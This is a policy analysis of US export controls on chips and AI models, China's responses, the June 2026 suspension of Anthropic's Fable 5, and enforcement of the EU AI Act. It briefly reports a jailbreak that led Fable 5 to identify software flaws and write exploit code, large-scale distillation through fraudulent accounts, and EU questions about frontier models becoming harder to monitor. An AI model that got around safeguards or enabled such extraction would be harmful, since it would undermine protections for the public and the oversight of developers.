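The delay between the American rule and the allied ones gave Chinese buyers time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling old Chinese orders that demand from other customers had delayed, so not all of the increase was stockpiling. Either way, Chinese factories got machines they can use for years, though the machines need spare parts and maintenance.

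### The Diffusion Rule, a bloc drawn by regulation

The Biden administration's last major rule would have divided almost the whole world into three tiers by access to chips, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit on what their companies could install within the tier |
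| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the UAE | About 50,000 H100-equivalent chips per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
| 3 | Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran | Refusal of nearly all licence applications |

American companies that wanted a general authorisation to build abroad had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and three quarters in Tier 1 as a whole. They could put no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. CSIS calculated that the cap of 50,000 H100s would allow only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, because it counted processing power and each GB300 has more. The stated aim was to keep Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the frontier.

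The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had some features of a club. A company in a Tier 2 country could install up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if it met strict security standards and cut its supply-chain ties with China. The framework justified this by citing the danger that advanced models would help people make weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks or carry out mass surveillance. The conditions would have made chips and models harder to steal, but would not have made the models themselves safer.

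The Diffusion Rule would have drawn a boundary around 18 allies without giving them a say. Washington chose them, apparently favouring countries whose export laws resembled its own. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were included. Poland and the Baltic states, among Washington's most loyal supporters in Europe, were in the same tier as Yemen. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* criticised the rule for fracturing the EU's internal market.

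Critics expected the excluded countries to seek AI technology elsewhere. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a two-tiered world order that was unlikely to work and might backfire. CSIS thought some Tier 2 countries might build a more modest set of AI technologies together to depend less on either great power, and that Chinese open-weight models would help them. Defenders could answer that a looser rule would let chips reach China through those countries.

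The disagreement was never tested, because in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's account of the rule that eventually replaced it, mentions protests from industry and American allies. The formal repeal came only in November 2026.

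### The H200s that China would not take

President Trump then relaxed the controls on China itself. In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. For chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, officials would now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming that they should refuse it. That ceiling was more than four times the threshold for the strictest limits in 2023.

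The seller had to show that Chinese orders would not delay American ones and that its shipments to China and Macau would total no more than half the units it had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from every shipment. The buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. The US government also collected a 25 percent tariff on H200s that passed through the United States on their way to China.

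For months, hardly any H200 chips reached China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries in July as negligible even though more buyers had licences. By then Beijing was the main obstacle. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that China had begun to admit some H200s for Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Each company was thought to have an American licence for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

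In November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which draws on Reuters. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth of them and related products in one quarter.

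The number in Hong Kong is twelve times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed India over three years without special approval. American policy had changed greatly in less than two years, and Beijing could reasonably doubt that the new policy would last.

China's refusal of the H200s is the best evidence that the controls have strengthened its drive to replace American chips. Its companies wanted the chips and faced growing demand for compute, yet the government held them back to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. In the short term, this kept Chinese compute scarce, which is also what Washington wanted. The refusal also suggests that China's leaders don't believe the next year or two will decide everything, since a government that believed this would probably have taken the chips and built its own as well.

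### November 2026: from chips to data centres

Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad without importing chips. CSIS cited a projection that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, enough to power several hundred thousand advanced processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the newest control as a way to stop companies from using such rentals to get around existing controls.

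Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to linked data centres as well as single ones, so a company cannot avoid it by splitting its chips between buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use.

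Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies, because officials think chips sent there are more likely to be diverted to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that exports to the UAE need a licence too, and that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for the easier treatment given to those in closer allies. Singapore, the UAE and Israel have all signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Washington calls them trusted partners but still treats them as a risk in its export controls. All three were also in Tier 2 of the rule that the administration has just repealed.

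It is too early to know what this rule will do to Chinese compute. It could matter more than the H200 decision, because it affects capacity that Chinese developers already use.

### How much compute does China have?

Estimates of Chinese compute differ widely. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues assembled public records of about 500 systems and found that the United States had roughly 75 percent of the systems' total performance and China 15 percent. But they thought their data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have become more secretive about what they install.

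Counting Chinese-made chips is no easier. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He did not publish his method, and as the official in charge of the controls, he had an interest in a low figure. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. If Huawei met that target, its 910C output for the year was about equal to the number of faster H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

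Some of Huawei's output also relied on dies made by TSMC in Taiwan. Gregory Allen, a researcher who relied on accounts from government officials, reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these dies. The 910C uses two dies, so this would be enough for up to a million chips. Huawei's 2025 sales are therefore a poor measure of how many advanced processors Chinese factories can make by themselves. The equipment controls target that domestic capacity, which will matter more once the stock of Taiwanese dies runs out.

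Smuggling limits how well officials can enforce these rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a central estimate of 140,000. Ten thousand chips would hardly matter, but several hundred thousand would be comparable to Kessler's figure for Huawei's entire production.

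### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers can compare models more easily than they can count chips. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks and estimated that they were four to seven months behind.

These figures are weak evidence of how large a lead export controls have produced. Epoch's figure compares open models with closed ones, whichever country they come from. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the two gaps are related, but a Chinese company may have a stronger model that it has not published, and an American company certainly may. The British figure covers only two Chinese models, in one field, and a model can be close behind in finding software flaws but much further behind in biology.

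Both figures also measure what a model can do, but a chip shortage may instead limit how much the model can be used. A Chinese developer might put most of its compute into one excellent model and have too little left to serve many customers or run thousands of AI agents at once. CSIS thought in early 2025 that China's shortage mattered most for this kind of use. A developer can also shorten its lag by distilling an American model, which would hide some of the effect of the chip shortage.

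Most importantly, the lag of about four months doesn't show how much the controls slowed China, because Chinese models might have lagged even without them. If they would otherwise have been level with American models, the controls gained about four months. If they would have been four months behind anyway, the controls made no difference to the gap. The controls may even have narrowed it, if the chip shortage pushed Chinese engineers to find better methods than they would otherwise have looked for.

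To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to know how many chips Chinese developers have, including smuggled and rented ones, and how many they would have bought if Washington had let them. Nvidia could not meet demand for much of this period, so Chinese developers would have bought fewer chips than they wanted even without the controls. Researchers would also have to estimate how much the extra chips would have sped up progress, and how much China would have spent on its own chips and methods anyway.

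The H200 licences could have tested whether a lack of compute was holding Chinese developers back. If the developers had suddenly received hundreds of thousands of chips and caught up over the following year, that would have been strong evidence that it was. But Beijing blocked most of the imports. The November 2026 rule offers another test, because Chinese developers differ in how much computing power they rent abroad. If officials enforce the rule, and the developers that rent a lot then lose ground to those that rent little, the difference would give a rough measure of how much the rented chips had helped. It would be only rough because the developers that rent most abroad are also among the richest, and could outbid the others for chips at home.

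### China's rare-earth controls

China had restricted mineral exports in response to chip controls before it turned to rare earths. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for Biden's wider chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which manufacturers need for some semiconductors.

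China's controls on seven rare earths in April 2025 had more to do with tariffs, since they followed Trump's announcement of new duties on most of the world. In October China expanded them, copying the American method of controlling goods made in other countries. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, and officials would decide case by case on materials for the most advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses.

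The timing also points to retaliation. Ten days earlier, the United States had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business in which they owned at least half, which affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, China paused its October measures for a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the American ownership rule until 9 November 2026. Each government had made the other suspend a control. This is the clearest case of retaliation in the record, although the two countries were also fighting over tariffs, so the chip rules were not the only cause.

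Nordhaus assumed that nobody would retaliate against his climate club. In the chip trade, retaliation worked, and it may have made Washington more cautious for a time, since Trump approved the H200 sales about a month after the truce began. The race may not be safer as a result, because both governments now have strong reasons to stop relying on each other's supplies, and each step towards doing so removes a reason for restraint.

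The truce survived the next American rule, at least at first. China's commerce ministry complained that the data-centre controls of November 2026 broke an understanding between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures. Yet on 24 November it extended its suspension of the minerals ban. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that it had already extended the pause on the October rare-earth controls until 10 January 2027. Both extensions last only two months, compared with a year for the original pause, so Beijing can restore the restrictions quickly if talks fail. In Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out that China never lifted its general licensing requirements.

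### Was the lead spent on safety?

Defenders of the controls can make a good case without an exact estimate. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not a lack of money, and companies like ByteDance would have little reason to rent computers in Malaysia if they had enough at home. Defenders can also argue that China would have built its own chip industry even without the controls. It kept building after Washington offered it H200s. On this view, selling China more chips would help its developers now without making it any less determined to replace American chips with its own.

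The best answer from critics of the controls is that the offer to license H200 sales came too late. Chinese leaders had learned in 2022 that Washington could cut off their supply, and a licence that the next president might cancel could not reassure them. If so, lifting a control does not undo the harm it did, and the United States may be left with a shorter lead and a more hostile rival. The H200 episode fits both the critics' account and their opponents', because nobody knows what Beijing would have done without the controls.

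The two sides could settle that dispute and still not know whether the controls had reduced the risk of a disaster. A lead makes the world safer only if developers use it to be careful. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule because it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". He did not mention using that lead to slow down. The stated aim of the H200 rule is likewise American technological superiority. Its conditions protect American supply and keep the chips from military users. They could also have required Chinese buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities or report serious accidents in return for chips, but they do not.

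Export controls do not require American developers to spend their lead on safety, and competition among them discourages it. A government could find out how much of the lead its developers use for safety. It would need the date each company finished training a model, the date it released the model or began using it internally, and a record of the safety tests in between. If a company is four months ahead of the nearest Chinese developer and spends three of those months on tests that could still stop the release, it is using the lead for safety. If it releases the model after two weeks and starts training the next one, the controls have only given it a head start.

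## Can access to AI models be kept inside a bloc?

People abroad can use an AI model that stays on a server in the United States, whereas a chip has to cross a border before a foreign buyer can use it. In June 2026 the US government tried to keep foreigners from using two American models, and for two weeks no customers, including those in the United States, could use them.

### Four ways out

Outsiders can get hold of a model's abilities in four ways.

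| Route | What the outsider gets | What a bloc can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | Answers, but not the model itself | Close accounts, if the developer can tell who is behind them |
| Published weights | The whole model, permanently | Nothing after publication |
| Distillation | A copy of some abilities | Look for accounts that question the model on a large scale |
| Theft | The whole model, if the thief takes the weights | Guard the developer's servers and staff |

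Published weights are the strongest limit on a bloc's ability to restrict access to AI models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI. Even if the United States kept all its models at home, people abroad could still download Qwen or DeepSeek.

Because of these routes, García-Herrero argues that governments can restrict access to hardware but software will still leak out. According to the digest Caixin publishes with her commentary, officials who wanted to restrict open-weight models would have to police every developer and business that uses one. Distillation leaves almost no trace. Her argument is weaker for the newest closed models. If a developer serves a model only to a few hundred vetted organisations, its abilities may take months to spread, which may be all the time a bloc needs to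 repair its software.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models, using more than 16 million exchanges collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 670 exchanges per account, so each account might look like a busy programmer's. In April the White House accused Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation, which China rejected. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because the American companies hold the records. Even an accurate count of exchanges would not show how much a Chinese model had gained from them.

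### Why governments try anyway

The strongest reason to confine a model to a bloc is that it can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that its Mythos 5 model does this better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity. Defenders therefore want to have such a list before attackers do.

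Governments also worry that AI models could help with weapons. Amodei has warned that Chinese models could give China military superiority or make biological attacks easier, according to the AI Central newsletter article *Tug-of-War*. American officials have some experience of what a military can do with a frontier model, since US defence and security agencies have reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*).

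### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. In his letter he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times (2026). Freifeld, who saw a copy for Reuters, reports that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not explain in the letter how they might do so.

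According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available. The company says Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people.

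The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, much weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code. The models tested included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI in Beijing. If Anthropic is right, Chinese intelligence could get everything the jailbreak offered from a Chinese model.

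Anthropic had an interest in that result, although more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. He also said that the letters imposing such orders do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Officials could therefore cut off Pax Silica's partners without the consent of the State Department, which runs Pax Silica.

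Two weeks after the order, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and found that it blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

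The White House adviser David Sacks had written that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release. Officials were using a law about foreigners to try to get a safeguard repaired, so the order worked more like a product recall than a lasting boundary.

### Is an answer an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau privately tell a company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach foreign military intelligence.

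Both depend on treating access to a model as an export. American law counts releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau had advised that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to let the Bureau regulate remote access.

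Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government might cite distillation, since a user who can copy a model's abilities from its answers has in a sense received the technology. It finds this argument weak because programmers can also, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

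An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the order a week later but kept its claim to the power. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. (The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres avoids the legal difficulty, because it requires licences for shipping chips, which are plainly exports.)

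### Did customers move to Chinese models?

Critics of the order warned that it would send customers to China. AI Central cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. American firms' use of Chinese models there rose from about 11 percent of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) before February to more than 30 percent in a typical week, with a peak of 46 percent.

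Chinese models became much more popular on OpenRouter in 2026, but these figures do not show that the suspension was the cause. They start four months before the order, and the newsletter does not date the peak. A jump in OpenRouter's weekly figures just after 12 June and a fall after 1 July would be stronger evidence. Even then, the figures would cover only developers who use a service designed to make switching easy, not companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through a large cloud provider.

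Chinese models' share of tokens also overstates their share of revenue, because they cost roughly 60 to 90 percent less than American ones. For example, if American models cost $10 per million tokens and Chinese models cost $2, a 30 percent share of tokens would give Chinese models about 8 percent of the revenue.

The newsletter's only named example is Lindy, an AI startup that moved all its traffic to DeepSeek during the suspension. Lindy expected the switch to save it millions of dollars, so it had a reason to move anyway. Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged during the administration's wider dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, which had reached a crisis in February. The suspension probably led some firms to try a Chinese model sooner, but there is little evidence so far of a large, lasting shift.

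A shift to Chinese open-weight models would affect safety as well as sales. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which these models were far easier to jailbreak than American ones. If keeping access inside a bloc pushes users towards them, more people will use models with weaker safeguards.

### Beijing considers a boundary of its own

China may stop publishing its best models. In June, its authorities consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones, according to a Reuters report summarised in Knobloch's *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*. The talks covered open and closed models, including some unreleased ones (Fortune, 2026). Officials also discussed making it a national security offence to leak or steal the technology, and limiting who may fund Chinese AI startups.

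Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) infers that Beijing wants the kind of control over dangerous models that Washington was already exercising. The meetings took place in the same month as the American order, which is consistent with this reading. But this is an analyst's interpretation, and China has its own security reasons. The evidence for the hardening hypothesis would be stronger if Chinese officials named the American restrictions as their reason.

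In August Beijing was still considering the idea. Limits on new models would stop part of the leak that García-Herrero describes, but nobody could recall the weights already in circulation. The limits would also undercut WAICO, whose launch Xi Jinping used to promote China's open-weight technology. Countries that now treat Chinese models as a backup in case the United States cuts off access would face the same risk from China.

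### The case for tiered access

Under tiered access, a developer gives the most capable version of its model to a short list of vetted users and a more restricted version to everyone else. Anthropic kept to this approach in September, when it made Fable 5.1 generally available and reserved Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Tiers suit models better than a ban on foreigners because a company can check a few hundred organisations far more thoroughly than hundreds of millions of users.

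Allied countries have a good claim to a place in the top tier, since they run much of the same software as the United States. If an Australian agency finds a flaw in a widely used operating system and the manufacturer repairs it, American users are safer too. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that Europe needed Mythos to protect its energy, water and health networks. Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan makes a similar case for the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, in Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

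Allied institutes can also help to make the models safer. Before the launch of Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute was among the organisations that tried to break its safeguards. The order of 12 June applied equally to British testers and Russian spies. Officials were worried about a jailbreak that had already been found, but the order shut out people who might have found others.

Tiered access has risks too. A password or a model's answers can leak from any new partner, and somebody has to decide who gets access. The organisations approved on 26 June were American and run or defend critical infrastructure, while Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting four days later. In July CNBC reported that the White House had begun to decide who received new models early, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approved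 releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

### What the cut-off did to allies' trust

The order came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, met in Evian, France. The EU said the order showed the need for "technological sovereignty", and Canada's leader pointed to the risk of relying on a few American companies, Semafor reports. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined a summit session on access to frontier models, the first time AI company chiefs had done so, according to the G7 Research Group.

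India had more reason than most to feel let down, because it had signed the Pax Silica Declaration in February, and in early June Anthropic had given Indian organisations access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model, for security testing. At the Pax Silica summit in Washington on 24 June, India's top IT official, S. Krishnan, raised the matter with Jacob Helberg, who runs the initiative. Krishnan said afterwards that the Americans had assured him that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access* reports that Helberg publicly promised only "a gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models.

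That assurance gives India little security in its current form. Only the Indian side has described it. It covers access that India already has, and this gives Washington a reason to grant less in future. Two days later, Lutnick kept the right to change his list of approved organisations at any time. Krishnan said India would have to wait and see. In ETV Bharat's *Assured That Access To AI Tech Once Provided Will Not Be Cut-Off* (2026), he also argues that a country needs at least three or four trusted suppliers of important technologies.

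Yet the allies did not leave. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU were among nine new signatories of the Declaration announced on the day Krishnan met Helberg, while Fable 5 was still switched off. India signed Washington's next text in November. Governments that depend on American models may have decided that membership would give them more influence over access. Their loss of trust shows more in their talk of using other suppliers and building their own AI.

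O'Keefe advised an allied bloc to share things it can switch off, so that it can punish members that break the rules. The punishment is useful only if members can avoid it by following the rules. In June, India lost access to Fable 5 at the same time as countries that had never signed an agreement, though no ally had been accused of breaking a rule. To make membership more valuable, Washington could publish the grounds on which it will suspend a model, give allies notice, and guarantee that named allied agencies and testing institutes will keep their access.

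## Does the EU AI Act make Europe a bloc of its own?

The European Union can stop a company from selling an American AI model to its 450 million inhabitants, though it cannot switch the model off. This power over market access is the basis of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Article 2 applies the law to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Article 54 also requires most general-purpose model providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

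The AI Act makes the EU an unusual AI bloc. A company's duties depend on what it sells, not where it comes from, so Mistral, in Paris, has the same duties as OpenAI. A company can enter the EU market by meeting the Act's conditions, without its government having to join anything.

### What the Act requires of the most capable models

The strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do harm on a large scale. As adopted, Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations). Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40 percent of peak speed would reach that total in about a month.

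A compute threshold is simple to apply but can miss efficient models. Researchers often estimate training compute like this:

training compute = 6 × parameters used for each token × number of training tokens

DeepSeek reported that V3, one of the strongest open-weight models of its time, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, a third of the European threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or how many businesses use it.

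| Article | Duty or power |
|---|---|
| 52 | The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will |
| 53 | Providers of all general-purpose models document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (open-weight models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the documentation) |
| 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce the risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its servers against attack |
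| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information |
| 92 | The Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| 93 | The Commission can require changes, restrict a model's sale, or order its withdrawal or recall |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU appears to be the only one of the three blocs with binding safety duties for frontier developers. Providers must address risks including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion.

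These duties cover only part of the AI race. Article 2 exempts military and national-security uses, where rival governments have most reason to fear each other. The duties also depend on a company placing a model on the European market. An American developer that used its strongest model only in its own research would largely escape them.

### How European rules spread

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond Europe because firms or governments find it worthwhile to adopt them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term in 2012. She distinguishes two routes. A company may follow the European rule everywhere because separate products would cost more, as Microsoft did in 2018 when it offered customers worldwide the main rights in the EU's data protection law. Or other governments may write similar laws, as Brazil did for data protection.

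Bradford expects the first route to work only if the EU has a large market, the expertise to enforce its rules, and stricter rules than other places. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move, such as sales to European consumers, and a company must find it difficult or expensive to make one version of its product for Europe and another for everyone else.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this reasoning to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would spread by both routes. They thought companies were most likely to adopt one standard for systems the Act calls high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, especially when large American technology companies made them.

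That prediction cannot be tested yet. High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, so they provide the best available test of the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung could not fully assess those duties, because they mainly analysed a 2021 draft that had no separate rules for such models.

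### Have companies adopted one standard?

The Act states the duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. For example, the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

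*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the law still binds Meta, which must show in some other way that it complies. Soares mentions no Chinese developer among the signatories.

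This looks like a success for the first route, since most of the leading American developers accepted European safety rules that their own federal government does not impose. Frontier models also meet Bradford's last condition unusually well. Training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive, and the results of testing a model for dangerous abilities are as useful outside Europe as inside it. Developers can much more easily label AI-generated images only in Europe.

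But the signatures do not show how much these companies changed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and the Code resembles them in many ways. California also adopted a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish such frameworks and report serious incidents, so a company might keep one worldwide standard even if the EU repealed its Act. Better evidence would be a test or safeguard that a developer introduced for the Code and then used everywhere.

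### Have governments copied the law?

Among the large AI economies, South Korea has come closest to copying the EU AI Act. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" systems and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. However, its safety duties apply only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). Vietnam and Kazakhstan have also passed laws that sort AI systems by risk. Both belong to WAICO, so a state can borrow from European law and still join another bloc.

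Other countries have copied the Act only in part or have stopped copying it. GIGA describes South Africa's national policy framework, which is not a law, as similar to the EU's rules. In 2025, GIGA found that many of the drafts in Brazil, Argentina and Mexico lacked precision and ways to enforce them. Japan was moving towards stricter regulation but then chose a mix of European and American ideas, and its 2025 AI law contains no penalties. Canada's bill, which shared the Act's focus on high-risk uses, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

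Governments have thus copied the idea of sorting AI by risk more readily than the strict duties and large fines. The second route has given the EU influence over how other countries write their laws, but has done little to bind frontier developers. The European delay may discourage further copying, because governments cannot yet see how the rules for high-risk systems work in practice. The European Commission's official page on the law, *AI Act*, nevertheless claims that the Act positions Europe to play a leading role globally.

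### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office now enforces them with advice from a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect.

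On 29 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers, including makers of some of the most advanced models, about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. Some of them may have had more time, because the Act gives providers until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Even so, judging by the number of companies, compliance appears much patchier outside the few large companies that signed the Code.

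By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could give European officials information about dangerous failures that other governments have no legal right to demand.

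Asking questions is the mildest of the Commission's powers, and there was no public sign by then that it had fined a developer or restricted a model. Several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to go further if the answers warranted it, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for officials who could check claims about compute and test results. With 36 evaluators, the Office can examine a few models closely but has to accept many of developers' claims without checking them.

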